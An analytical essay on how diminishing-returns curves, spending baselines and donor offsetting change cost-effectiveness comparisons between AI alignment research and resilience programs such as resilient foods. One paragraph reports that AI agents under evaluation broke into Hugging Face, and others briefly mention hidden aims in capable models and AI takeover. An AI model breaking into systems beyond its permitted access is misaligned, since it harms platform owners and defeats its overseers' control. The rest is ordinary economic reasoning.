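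Estimates of η for AI safety are rough too. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast funders should spend money on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. In the model, a year's research is proportional to that year's spending raised to the power 0.3, which corresponds to an η of 0.7. In the invented example, that η makes resilience 2.5 times better. But their 90% interval corresponds to an η between 0.4 and 0.9. At 0.4, alignment is 1.6 times better, and at 0.9, resilience is about six times better. Cook, who supplied the estimates, wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each parameter, "sometimes no more".

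Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, reproduces estimates that lead exposure kills about 0.9 million people a year and malaria about 0.6 million. Philanthropic and aid spending is about $2.5 billion a year on malaria and $10 million to $15 million on lead. If deaths serve as the weight and both problems are equally tractable, the same arithmetic implies that the next dollar does about 300 times as much good against lead as against malaria under logarithmic returns, and about 11 times as much at η = 0.375. Oehlsen also divides spending by years of healthy life lost, which gives 45 cents per year lost for lead and roughly a hundred times more for malaria and tuberculosis. That rule of thumb helps find overlooked problems, but it ranks them as if returns were logarithmic. Lead comes out well ahead on either curve, but the comparison between alignment and resilience could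 be much closer.

A donor can also use the formula to infer other funders' beliefs from their spending. If those funders had divided their money optimally, a spending ratio of 100 to 1 would imply a weight ratio of 100 at η = 1 but only 10 at η = 0.5. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that low spending is a weak sign of high marginal value when other funders are well informed and share the donor's values, because they would already have moved money to where it did the most good. A donor considering resilience therefore has to judge whether the field is small because others have overlooked it or because they have looked and found little to fund.

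### Dividing a larger sum

A funder with more than a few dollars should put money into the field with the higher marginal return until the two returns are equal, and then divide the rest so that they stay equal. For a shared η, the returns are equal when

alignment spending ÷ resilience spending = (alignment weight ÷ resilience weight)^(1/η)

| η | Where new money goes first | Best split afterwards, alignment to resilience |
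|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resilience, until it reaches $100 million | 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | Both at once | 100 to 1 |
| 0.375 | Alignment, until it reaches about $4,640 million | 464 to 1 |
| 0 | Alignment | Everything to alignment |

At η = 1, the first $90 million of new money all goes to resilience. After that, $10 million of every $11 million goes to alignment and $1 million to resilience. Accepting the logarithmic curve and the 10 to 1 weights therefore means giving resilience priority now and alignment most of the money later.

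The better field for a large grant can also differ from the better field for the first dollar. If η = 1, $90 million does only 2.7 times as much good in resilience as in alignment, because resilience's return falls tenfold as the money arrives. If η = 0.5, the first dollar does equally well in either field, but the whole $90 million does twice as much good in alignment, because it would expand alignment by 9% and resilience tenfold. The break-even exponent is about 0.7 for a grant of this size, compared with 0.5 for the first dollar.

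When η is low, the exponent 1/η makes the best split very sensitive to the weights. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used a spreadsheet to divide a hypothetical $2.5 billion among four kinds of benefit, with η at 0.375 for three of them and 0.5 for the fourth. When health and income gains had equal weight, health and income programs in poor countries each received $1,074 million. When the weight on health doubled, the health programs received $2,035 million and the income programs $321 million. The ratio between them is 6.3, or 2 to the power 1/0.375.

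By the spreadsheet's estimate, dividing the money by the old weights still achieves 92% of the possible good if the doubled weight on health is correct. Both categories start with no spending, so each gets enough money to fund its best opportunities under either split. A funder choosing between alignment and resilience is less protected from wrong weights, because one field's best opportunities may already be funded and the whole grant may go to the wrong field.

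### When the two fields have different curves

Returns may diminish at different rates in the two fields. Open Philanthropy used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's recommended charities, which mostly deliver health goods such as vitamin supplements on a large scale. At that value, doubling the funding lowers the marginal return by 23%. Open Philanthropy expected research and advocacy, which depend more on skilled people, to have returns closer to logarithmic (η = 1), where doubling the funding lowers the marginal return by 50%. By analogy, alignment research might have an η of 1, and a resilience field made up mostly of stockpiles might have an η of 0.375.

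When two fields have different exponents, "ten times the weight" is ambiguous, because the ratio between their marginal returns depends on the level of spending at which it is measured. Open Philanthropy's spreadsheet resolves this by setting an anchor for each field, which is a marginal return A at a stated level of spending B. The marginal return at any other level S is then A × (B/S)^η. The table applies this method to the invented example, with η = 1 for alignment and η = 0.375 for resilience. In each row, alignment's return is ten times that of resilience when both fields have spent the anchor amount.

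| Anchor | Alignment's marginal return ÷ resilience's, at current spending |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.02 |
| $10 million | 0.1 |
| $100 million | 0.4 |
| $1,000 million | 1.8 |

Every row uses the same curves and the same 10 to 1 weights, but the results range from resilience being 42 times better to alignment being 1.8 times better. A modeller who gives each field a weight and a different exponent has therefore also chosen an anchor, probably without noticing. The most defensible anchor is a spending level at which someone has actually judged what each field achieves.

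When the exponent is shared but uncertain, the choice of anchor can also change which field has the higher expected return. If η is equally likely to be 1 or 0.375 for both fields, the expected return is 1.5 times higher in alignment with a $1 million anchor, but about five times higher in resilience with a $1 billion anchor.

As budgets grow, the field with the lower η should get a growing share. With the $100 million anchor, all new money goes to resilience until it reaches $100 million, just as it does when both exponents are 1. But when alignment reaches $2 billion, resilience should have $635 million, and at about $4 billion the two fields should be the same size. Open Philanthropy drew this conclusion about its own giving. It had planned to give about 10% of its money to charities like those GiveWell recommends, and as its assets grew it decided on a modestly higher share.

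*Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) points out that a spending figure is of little use until it is translated into a position on a field's returns curve, and that these curves differ in scale as well as shape. A hundred million dollars might be a great deal for a program that designs edible bacteria and very little for one that replaces transformers. *Against neglectedness* notes that the usual argument for diminishing returns assumes each new recruit is as competent as the earlier ones. If a larger field attracts better people, returns fall more slowly than one would expect from the list of remaining problems.

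### What "ten times the weight" measures

Few people have an opinion about the good that a field would do at some hypothetical level of spending. It is easier to ask what would happen if the field doubled. Let E be the benefit of doubling a field from its current spending S. On an isoelastic curve, the marginal return is then

(E ÷ S) × (1 − η) ÷ (2^(1−η) − 1)

The last factor equals 1 when η is 0, 1.15 when it is 0.375 and 1.21 when it is 0.5, and it approaches 1.44 (1 ÷ ln 2) as η approaches 1. Two fields with the same η have the same factor, so it cancels when one return is divided by the other, leaving only E ÷ S for each field.

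Suppose an adviser judges that doubling alignment research, for another $1,000 million, would do ten times as much good as doubling resilience, for another $10 million. The marginal return on alignment research divided by that on resilience is then (10 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 0.1, so an extra dollar does ten times as much good in resilience. This holds whether the two fields share an η of 1, 0.375 or 0. If their values of η differ but both lie between 0 and 1, the ratio stays between 0.07 and 0.14.

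This is consistent with the first example, in which the curve reversed the answer, because the two examples use "ten to one" differently. In the first it compares the fields at equal spending, and in the second it compares the effects of growing each field by the same proportion. The two meanings are the same under logarithmic returns. At η = 0.5, however, a judgement that doubling alignment would do ten times as much good as doubling resilience translates into equal weights at equal spending. Someone who holds that judgement should therefore change the weights when changing η, because leaving them at 10 to 1 would change the judgement as well as the curve.

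When an estimate is for doubling a field's spending, the exponent hardly matters, because the curve bends little between the current level and twice that level. The exponent matters more when the estimate is for a larger program. Suppose the adviser instead estimates that expanding resilience from $10 million to $1,000 million would do a fifth as much good as doubling alignment. To find the value of the first added resilience dollar, a modeller has to decide how that benefit is spread over a hundredfold increase in spending.

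| Shared η | Alignment's marginal return ÷ resilience's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 |
| 0.375 | 1.55 |
| 0 | 4.95 |

At η = 1, the first $90 million of the $990 million produces half of the program's benefit, while at η = 0 it produces only an eleventh. Calibrating to the value of the whole program is tempting for resilience, because planners can often estimate the cost and value of a complete stockpile more easily than the effect of doubling a tiny program. This calibration also makes the choice of η matter most in the small field.

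Some modellers estimate a field's marginal return from everything it has achieved so far. If η is below 1 and the curve starts from zero, the marginal return is 1 − η times the average return, so a field with an η of 0.375 gets 62.5% of its average return from the next dollar. This method fails when η is 1 or more because the first thing the field does would have infinite value, as a commenter under *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* noticed. A modeller who uses logarithmic returns (η = 1) therefore has to calibrate them over a range that starts above zero.

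Cook and Corlouer's model is complicated, but its results follow a very nearly logarithmic curve for budgets between $2 billion and $40 billion. The model combines diminishing returns to annual spending with an S-shaped relation between preparedness and success. They estimated that funders had $4 billion and then varied that amount. Success, measured as a probability discounted for the time until AGI arrives, was 0.219 with half that money, 0.317 with all of it and 0.668 with ten times as much. The gain was about 0.10 for the doubling to $4 billion and about 0.11 for each doubling from there to $40 billion. Below $2 billion, each doubling added only about half as much, because the funders were still on the slow early part of the S. These numbers depend on about 40 inputs that Cook mostly guessed, but they suggest that an η near 1 for the value of a whole budget is compatible with a lower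 η for a single year's research.

### Which spending counts

Each field's starting point on its curve may be this year's budget, everything spent to date, or the total it will have spent when a catastrophe or a very capable AI system arrives. Suppose that $1,000 million and $10 million are annual budgets, and that for a long time alignment spending has grown by 25% a year and resilience spending by 3%. Total spending to date is then about five times the current budget for alignment and about 34 times the current budget for resilience.

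| Baseline | Alignment | Resilience | Ratio at η = 1 | Ratio at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's budget | $1,000 million | $10 million | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total to date | $5,000 million | $343 million | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Total in five years | $15,300 million | $398 million | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Resilience looks most neglected when the baseline is annual budgets, because they leave out its longer history. If both fields had always grown at the same rate, all three baselines would give the same ratio between the two fields.

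Annual budgets suit cases where returns diminish because of short-term limits, such as the number of good researchers a field can hire this year. They also suit defences that soon go out of date, including much of cyberdefence. Cook and Corlouer apply their curve to each year's spending separately, with past research helping only by adding to a stock of knowledge.

Total spending to date is a suitable measure for research whose results last, since earlier workers have already solved the easiest problems, but it should be discounted if old results lose their relevance. Cook and Corlouer guessed that the stock of AI safety research loses 3% of its value each year, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. At 20%, a field whose budget grows by 25% a year has a useful stock worth 2.8 years of its current budget, compared with 4.5 years at 3%. For physical goods such as respirators, a count of usable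 items is better than total or current spending, because money spent on expired ones no longer protects anybody.

The expected total is the right baseline when work brings benefits only at a later date. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models the extreme case, in which humanity survives if enough safety research exists when AGI arrives and goes extinct if it doesn't. When judging how neglected a problem is, Oehlsen likewise counts the attention it will probably receive in future as well as the attention it receives now.

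Cotton-Barratt argues that valuing research done now requires estimating how much further ahead it will put the field at each later date. In the example, an extra $1 million today puts alignment just under nine hours ahead, which is how long the field takes to spend that much. Five years later, the field is spending three times as fast, so the lead has shrunk to less than three hours. The same $1 million puts resilience about 36 days ahead now and about 31 days ahead in five years. These times alone don't determine which field is the better choice, because a lead is worth more in a field that is progressing quickly. But rapid future growth shortens the lead, which reduces the value of giving to a field today.

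For most purposes, the expected total is the best of the three for alignment research, because the field is growing and the main benefit lies in the future. For resilience, the best choice depends on the program. A pathogen detector protects people this year, so its current capacity matters, but research on emergency food might go unused for decades, so the expected total is a better guide.

A donor also has to decide whose spending to include. Oehlsen usually counts only money spent through channels a philanthropist might also fund, which leaves out private investment. If AI companies supplied $800 million of alignment's $1,000 million, leaving them out would raise the ratio at η = 1 from 0.1 to 0.5. Leaving out company spending would be a mistake wherever companies publish their results, because a published solution leaves everyone with one fewer easy problem to solve. Excluding it is more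 reasonable when the work solves a problem only inside one company.

### Donations that replace other spending

All these baselines treat other people's spending as fixed, but a donation may change it. Some people argue that much alignment funding only replaces work that would have happened anyway, and this argument has become more prominent since some serious AI incidents in 2026.

The argument has two parts. First, AI companies want to avoid lawsuits, regulation and damage to their brands, so they pay for safety work until another dollar spent on it is worth no more to them than another dollar spent on making their models more capable. If a donor pays for safety work that a company would have funded, the company saves money and may spend it on capabilities. Second, visible failures make companies, governments and the public worry and spend more on safety. That work prevents some failures,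 and then the worry fades and spending falls. Donated work that prevents visible failures therefore removes some of the pressure on everyone else to spend.

In a simple model, other funders reduce their safety spending by b dollars for every dollar that the field's total effort rises. A donation of D then raises the total by D ÷ (1 + b). If b is 1, others offset half the donation, and if b is 9, they offset 90% of it. In the invented example with η = 0.375, alignment is 1.8 times better than resilience, but it loses that advantage if others offset more than 44% of an alignment donation and none of a resilience donation.

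Under this model, other funders never fully offset a donation, and it achieves roughly nothing only if they respond very sharply to small changes in risk. They also respond late, so the donated work adds to safety in full until they adjust. A year of extra safety could matter a great deal if AI systems become dangerous during that year.

The 2026 incidents provide some evidence that companies become more cautious after visible failures. After AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause doesn't show how much OpenAI would have cut its safety work after a summer with fewer incidents, which is what b measures.

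Companies might also respond to safer models by moving faster. A reply under *Notes on risk compensation* argues that outside safety work causes this only if developers are already holding back a lot because of safety. If they are going as fast as they can, they have no restraint to relax, and safety work is simply good. The writer saw no such restraint and thought it might never appear. A two-week pause is only a little restraint, so the effect is probably small for now and would grow if companies agreed to slow down.

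The offset is largest for work that resembles what companies already do, such as training a model not to lie to users or take harmful actions. It should be close to zero for research on problems that cause no visible failures in today's models, including hidden aims that might matter only in much more capable systems. Tests that expose such aims could have a negative offset, because the warning signs they produce lead others to spend more.

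Some people go further and argue that too much early safety work can be harmful because it prevents small failures. They hope that a frightening but survivable incident will produce a treaty or strong regulation before AI systems are capable of taking over. This argument holds only if the incident stays survivable, governments respond well, and the safety work would prevent the incident without making later systems much safer. The argument would no longer apply once AI systems could take over, because a failure would no longer serve as a warning.

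Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their model is its treatment of research outside the funders' control. They suggest approximating that research with a higher discount rate, to allow for the chance that somebody else solves the problem first. To a first approximation, they think funders can ignore a little outside research, while a lot of it makes the funders' own schedule irrelevant.

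Donations to resilience can also replace other spending, so a fair comparison multiplies the ratio by the share of an alignment donation that adds to total alignment spending and divides it by the equivalent share for resilience. Cyberattacks are frequent and visible, and companies have their own reasons to defend themselves, so a donation to cyberdefence probably replaces a lot of other spending. Governments get no regular warning signs of a disaster that has never happened, so a donation to emergency food for one replaces very little. If the resilience money would go to food, this adjustment lowers the ratio and weakens the case for alignment. If it would go to protecting large companies' networks, the two shares may be about equal, leaving the ratio roughly unchanged.

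## Published models that compare the two fields

Two papers by the same four researchers quantitatively compare alignment research with a resilience program. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares AGI safety, which is close to alignment research, with work on foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms and bacteria grown on natural gas. These foods could feed people if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years, or make up for a smaller shock that cut world harvests by about a tenth. The paper's main result is that the next dollar does 100 to 400 times as much good in foods as in AGI safety. The logarithmic curve and the baseline account for a factor of ten to twenty of that difference.

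### How the 2022 model works

Denkenberger and colleagues measured both fields by the share of humanity's long-term potential that a dollar saves. They used a Monte Carlo method, giving each uncertain input a range instead of a single value. Software drew a value from every range and combined the draws into one result, repeating this 32,000 times. The paper reports how many times more cost-effective resilient foods are than alignment research on average, and the percentage of results in which foods save more per dollar, which the authors call confidence. A confidence of 98% therefore depends on the ranges being right.

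They ran the model with two sets of inputs, one from a survey and one from an expert. For the survey, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that researches these foods, sent questions to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, and eight replied. Four replies came from people affiliated with ALLFED and two came from the paper's authors, groups that probably overlap. For each draw, the software picked one of the eight answers at random, and Denkenberger supplied the inputs that the survey didn't cover. The expert inputs are the judgements of one person, Anders Sandberg, who is also an author.

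| Mean value of the input | Survey inputs | Expert inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning, research and development | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years that the preparations stay useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | about 0.6% | about 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the program prevents | 30% | 20% |
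| Yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss the program prevents | 30% | 30% |

Multiplying the survey means gives an annual saving of about 0.08% of humanity's long-term potential from preparing for nuclear war (0.6% × 42% × 30%) and about 0.12% from preparing for the smaller shortfalls (3% × 13% × 30%). The total of roughly 0.2% a year matches the figure in the paper. Over 20 years that comes to 3.9%, or about 480 millionths of humanity's potential for every $1 million spent.

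Sandberg thinks these disasters would do far less lasting damage, so his inputs give only 0.007% a year. But his program is cheaper and lasts nearly four times as long, which brings the result back up to about 130 millionths per $1 million.

### The AGI safety side

The Oxford Prioritisation Project originally built the AGI half of the model to value donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Denkenberger and colleagues later combined it with parts of a model by Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, who were both at the Future of Humanity Institute at the time. An earlier forum version of the food analysis, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, also drew on an existing AI safety model. The Oxford model was never formally published, but Denkenberger and colleagues considered it the only credible public model of its kind.

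With the mean inputs, the calculation goes as follows:

1. AGI is expected to cost humanity about 5.4% of its long-term potential. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 4.2% (a 16% total risk of existential catastrophe, 26% of it from AGI) with two thirds of the weight and 8% with one third.
2. By the time risky AGI systems exist, 500 researchers will be working on safety. Doubling the work would avert another 3% of the bad scenarios, so each of the 500 extra researchers averts 0.006% on average.
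3. Returns are logarithmic, so the first extra researcher achieves 1.4 times the average, as the doubling calibration implies. That makes 0.0084%.
4. Hiring one researcher today eventually adds 2.3 people to the field, which raises the effect to 0.019%.
5. A researcher costs $6 million over a career.

Six million dollars therefore averts 0.019% of a 5.4% loss, which works out at about 1.8 millionths of humanity's potential per $1 million.

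The paper describes this as the value of AGI safety research "at the $3 billion margin", which is the cost of 500 researchers at $6 million each. The AGI baseline is therefore the total that the field will have spent by the time the research is needed. The food baseline is only the amount spent so far, which was under $1 million, most of it volunteers' time.

Under logarithmic returns, the choice of baseline strongly affects the comparison. With a baseline of, say, $100 million already spent, the next dollar for AGI safety would have been worth 30 times as much, and the foods' lead would have shrunk from a factor of 400 to 13. Expected total spending is still the better baseline for AGI safety. For foods, spending to date suits a disaster that strikes next year. But the model also credits food preparations with 20 to 75 years of protection, and the baseline for the later years should include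 what other funders will have spent on foods by then, instead of assuming that they will spend nothing.

One of the AGI inputs favors the AGI side. The model counts the work of the 1.3 extra researchers that each hire attracts, but not their salaries. Including their cost at the same $6 million each would divide the return by 2.3. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge this. The food side has no similar bonus for attracting other people's work.

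### Results

Three versions of the food dollar appear in the results, each compared with the next dollar for AGI safety.

| Food dollar | Survey inputs: times better | Survey inputs: confidence | Expert inputs: times better | Expert inputs: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last dollar of the program | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |
| Average dollar of the program | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| Next dollar now | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |

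The preprint gives inconsistent figures for how much more the next dollar is worth than the average dollar. In the text, the next dollar is worth about 5 times the average with the survey inputs and 3 times with the expert inputs, but the table implies 20 and 10. The formula supports the table. If spending rises from $1 million to $100 million under logarithmic returns, the next dollar is worth 99 ÷ ln 100, or about 21 times the average. For a program that ends at $40 million, it is worth about 11 times the average. The 5 and the 3 are closer to the ratio between the average dollar and the last one, which is 4.7 and 3.8 under the formula, so the authors may have compared the wrong pair.

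The confidence levels also differ between versions. The preprint's abstract gives 86% and 99% for the survey inputs and 95% and 99% for the expert inputs. The abstract of the journal version, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), gives 84% and 98% for the survey inputs and 93% and 99% for the expert inputs, which match the table.

The published ratios of 20 and 10 are harder to explain. The mean inputs imply that the average food dollar is about 270 times better than the next AGI safety dollar with the survey inputs (480 ÷ 1.8) and about 75 times better with the expert inputs. The published ratios would require a mean return on AGI safety between 13 and 24 millionths per $1 million. But 95% of the model's draws are below 10 millionths, so the mean could be that high only if a few draws were enormous.

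The most likely source is the number of researchers. Denkenberger and colleagues gave it a bell-shaped distribution in which 5% of draws fall below 90. About 2% would then fall below zero, unless the software excludes them, and some would land just above it. Because the model divides by this number, a draw of one researcher makes the next researcher look 500 times as productive as usual. If that is what happened, the published ratios understate the foods' lead. The confidences would barely change, because they depend only on how many draws each side wins. Denkenberger and colleagues also consider the confidences more robust than the ratios.

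### How much of the lead comes from the curve

The average effect per dollar doesn't depend on the curve, because it is the program's total effect divided by its cost. With the survey inputs, the next dollar's 400-fold advantage is therefore a 20-fold advantage from the benefits and costs, multiplied by another factor of 20 from the logarithmic curve and the $1 million baseline.

That second factor can be recomputed by holding the program's total effect fixed and changing only how that effect is spread over the spending. At η = 0.5, the next dollar spent on food is worth about a quarter of its value under logarithmic returns. The value of the next dollar spent on AGI safety falls by a factor of only 1.2, because its estimate comes from a single doubling of spending, while the food estimate covers a hundredfold expansion.

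| Assumption | Next food dollar ÷ next AGI dollar, survey inputs | Expert inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, $1 million already spent (published) | 400 | 100 |
| η = 0.5, $1 million already spent | 120 | 41 |
| η = 0.375, $1 million already spent | 86 | 32 |
| η = 0, $1 million already spent | 27 | 14 |
| Logarithmic, $10 million already spent | 80 | 27 |
| η = 0.5, $10 million already spent | 51 | 22 |

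With the survey inputs, raising the baseline to $10 million makes the next dollar spent on food resilience a fifth as valuable. The higher baseline is reasonable for some purposes because companies have already spent money on mushrooms and on bacteria that digest natural gas. Denkenberger and colleagues say this could easily have saved a food program tens of millions of dollars. They argue, however, that the best first steps, such as preparing to use mass and social media during a catastrophe so that leaders hear about the foods, don't depend on that research. That argument is good for the first few hundred thousand dollars, but a donor considering a pilot factory should use the higher baseline.

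Foods stay ahead in every row of the table, so on these inputs the curve alone can't reverse the result. It can make the result much more fragile, though. Denkenberger and colleagues tested their conclusion by moving inputs to the pessimistic end of their ranges until the next AGI dollar became the better one. With the survey inputs this took three changes:

- The chance of nuclear war falls to 0.0048% a year.
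- A 10% shortfall costs only 0.005% of humanity's potential.
- The program prevents only 3% of the damage from a nuclear war.

The expert inputs needed five changes to put AGI safety ahead. None of these tests varied the curve or the baseline. Applying only the first two changes to the mean inputs reduces the foods' lead from 400 to about 1.4. With η = 0.5 or a $10 million baseline, those two changes would be enough to put AGI safety ahead.

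The curve also determines how much money foods should get. If returns stayed logarithmic beyond the planned program, an extra dollar would do equal good in either field once AGI safety had received $3 billion and foods had received about $600 million on the survey inputs, or about $160 million on the expert inputs. A funder who believes the model should therefore fund foods first but still expect to spend most of the money on AGI safety. The authors also concluded that foods should get more money than AGI safety in the near term, because AGI safety was receiving about $10 million a year and most of the $100 million for foods should be spent within a few years.

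### Objections and replies

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published evaluations of the paper in May 2023. The three reviewers gave it overall ratings of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. The lowest came from Bates (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*. Bates, who works on cost-effectiveness analysis, was surprised that the authors had not tested any other curve, given that the whole argument depends on the curve.

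Bates also thought that the logarithmic curve contradicted the survey. The survey asked about the effect of spending about $100 million, which suggests a program that pays to invent the foods. If the invention costs $86 million, spending achieves nothing until it reaches that amount. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues replied in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2023) that the program consists of separate research, planning and piloting, and that some of the early work is cheap and raises the chance of success. They pointed to recent progress in working out which foods could feed the most people at the lowest cost.

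The authors are probably right about the shape of the returns curve, since emergency plans and small experiments have some value even if nobody ever builds a pilot plant. But they give no reason why returns should fall as fast as the logarithmic curve implies. Bates's objection also matters less to a donor who could pay for the whole program, because the relevant figure is then the average return per dollar. By that measure, foods are still 20 or 10 times better whether the benefits arrive smoothly or all at once.

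The cost estimate is a bigger problem. Bates called it absurd on its face that $86 million could prevent about 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war, and noted that the estimate leaves out the cost of spreading the knowledge and assumes that food distribution survives the war. The authors agreed that their cost was probably too low and said they had since raised it, but they didn't give a new figure in the reply.

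How much the cost estimate matters depends on which dollar a donor is considering. Suppose the same total effect costs $1 billion instead of $100 million. With the survey inputs, the average dollar goes from 20 times as good as a dollar spent on AGI safety to twice as good, and the last dollar goes from 6 times as good to less than half as good. The next dollar falls only from 400 times as good to about 270, because on a logarithmic curve that starts from $1 million, its value hardly depends on the cost of the whole program. The paper's most impressive ratio is therefore the least sensitive to the program's cost, which is the paper's weakest input.

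Bates objected that the survey had only eight replies, that these included the authors' own answers, and that Sandberg's judgements were presented as a separate "expert" model when they were in effect a survey of one person. The authors replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey inputs before choosing his own, but accepted that people in such a small field could be anchored on the same early estimates. Bates suggested rerunning the model without the answers from ALLFED affiliates, which would be easy and would help.

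The two sets of inputs agree on the ratio but disagree on nearly everything else, so their agreement isn't strong evidence. In the survey set, about 60% of the benefit comes from the 10% shortfalls, and in the expert set almost none does. Bates doubted the shortfall part because companies would have a strong incentive to develop these foods anyway if they were cheap enough to feed poor people when prices rose. In the paper, Denkenberger and colleagues say that existing companies are not focusing on global catastrophes. If Bates is right and the benefit from the shortfalls would arrive without donors, the lead of 400 drops to about 160, and Sandberg's lead of 100 doesn't change.

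Bates also disliked the comparison with AGI safety, because an exceptionally poor case for AGI safety would make a mediocre case for foods look good. A comparison with doing nothing would avoid this. The authors said that they chose AGI safety because many people consider AGI the greatest existential risk, and that they wanted to attract money to foods without taking it from AGI safety. They also offered a different benchmark, an Open Philanthropy estimate that its last dollar reduced existential risk at a rate of 0.05 basis points per $1 billion (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). They calculated that foods reduce it by about 500 basis points per $1 billion, 10,000 times as much.

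The mean inputs for AGI safety give about 17 basis points per $1 billion, some 350 times the Open Philanthropy figure, so AGI safety isn't a poor investment by that standard. But a model that values one field at hundreds of times a large funder's last dollar and the other at thousands is probably too optimistic about both. The ratio between them is reliable only if the model overestimates both by about the same factor.

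Anca Hanea, a specialist in modelling uncertainty who rated the paper 80, asked what it meant to treat the two halves of the model as independent. The authors accepted that they are not really independent, since a nuclear war before AGI might delay it for a long time, and AI systems might end up in command of nuclear weapons. They said modelling these links properly would have taken a considerable section of the paper. They also left discounting of future benefits for later work. Neither omission obviously favours one field.

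### Loss of electricity and industry

A year earlier, the same four people had used the same method on another resilience program. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, considered disasters such as an extreme solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack, or a pandemic so severe that power stations lost their staff. They proposed no hardening of power grids, which they estimated would cost about $20 billion in the United States alone against just solar storms and electromagnetic pulses. Their program would pay for:

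- a network of shortwave radios with its own backup power, costing about $5 million, that could reach 80% of the world's population within a day's journey without motor vehicles;
- tested instructions for getting safe water and for farming with hand tools and animals;
- plans for governments to move people to places where they could be fed.

They put the total at about $30 million, or $50 million in Sandberg's version.

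The first set of inputs came partly from a 2018 poll of the audience at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. People chose from broad ranges, and the authors recorded everyone who chose "10% to 100%" as 30%. The poll implies that spending $30 million would cut the long-term damage from a global loss of industry by about 40%, while Sandberg's estimate was 3%.

The AGI safety estimate again used the $3 billion margin. Before running the inherited model, the authors dropped one of its two methods, raised the cost of a researcher and switched from the average to the marginal researcher. Together these changes about doubled the estimated value of AGI safety and made it considerably more uncertain. So the AGI half of both papers reflects the authors' own choices as well as the Oxford group's.

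| Dollar spent on preparing for loss of industry | Confidence that it beats AGI safety, poll inputs | Confidence, Sandberg's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 millionth | about 88% | about 50% |
| The next one now | over 99% | about 99% |

Sandberg's inputs give about 50% confidence for the 30 millionth dollar and 99% for the next dollar, and the higher figure comes almost entirely from the assumed returns curve and baseline for past spending. The authors estimated that the equivalent of less than $100,000 had gone into this work, so under logarithmic returns the next dollar is worth 300 times as much as the 30 millionth. The ratio would fall to 17 if returns diminished more slowly (η = 0.5), or to 30 with logarithmic returns and a $1 million baseline.

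The low baseline can be doubted for the same reason as the one for foods. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people had already spent perhaps tens of millions of dollars, which the program would otherwise have needed, on less industrial farming and open designs for basic equipment. As before, they argue that the first steps would still be very valuable, such as collecting instructions for making farm tools and giving them to people who own shortwave radios. Their conclusion about the next dollar held when they set four to seven of the most important inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges, but those inputs again did not include the shape of the curve.

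In a manuscript version of their paper, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues say that AGI safety is more important overall and deserves more total money, but that preparing for electricity loss is better value now. Denkenberger's university, the University of Alaska Fairbanks, made the same distinction in its announcement, *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics*.

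### The curve in Jones's model

Jones modelled spending on AI risk alone. His curve is almost straight at small budgets, unlike the logarithmic one.

He values a life at $10 million, as US agencies commonly do, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With his baseline values, spending can remove half of a 1% extinction risk, and people would be willing to give up about 60% of one year's GDP for that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if he places no value on future generations.

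Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the uncertain values drawn from ranges. The average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations the best amount was zero. This can happen because the first dollar on Jones's curve has a limited return, which may be lower than the value of consuming the dollar. He gives an approximate test: the best amount is zero if the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, multiplied by the number of years available and the willingness to pay, is below 1. With his baseline values the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and if spending were five times less effective it would be 0.6. A logarithmic curve that starts from zero spending can never make zero the best amount, because its first dollar has an unlimited return.

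As spending becomes more effective, the best budget can rise and then fall. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, the best budget is 7.2% of GDP. If it would remove 50%, the best budget rises to 15.8%. If it would remove 80%, the best budget falls to 12.5%, because less money is needed to remove most of the risk.

Jones's curve can be compared with the AGI half of the 2022 model by calculating how much of the danger the same spending would remove under each. The table uses a US GDP of $29 trillion and extends the logarithmic curve far beyond the range for which anyone estimated it.

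| Extra spending on AI risk | Share of the risk removed, 2022 model | Share removed, Jones's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 3% | 0.004% |
| $46 trillion (15.8% of GDP for ten years) | 42% | 33% |

The two curves give roughly similar estimates for an effort costing tens of trillions of dollars, but their estimates for the next $3 billion differ by a factor of about 800. Neither curve is fitted to any record of what safety research has achieved. The 3% is a guess, with a range of 0.1% to 10%, but it at least applies to a budget of the relevant size, while Jones chose his values to describe the effect of spending a whole year's GDP.

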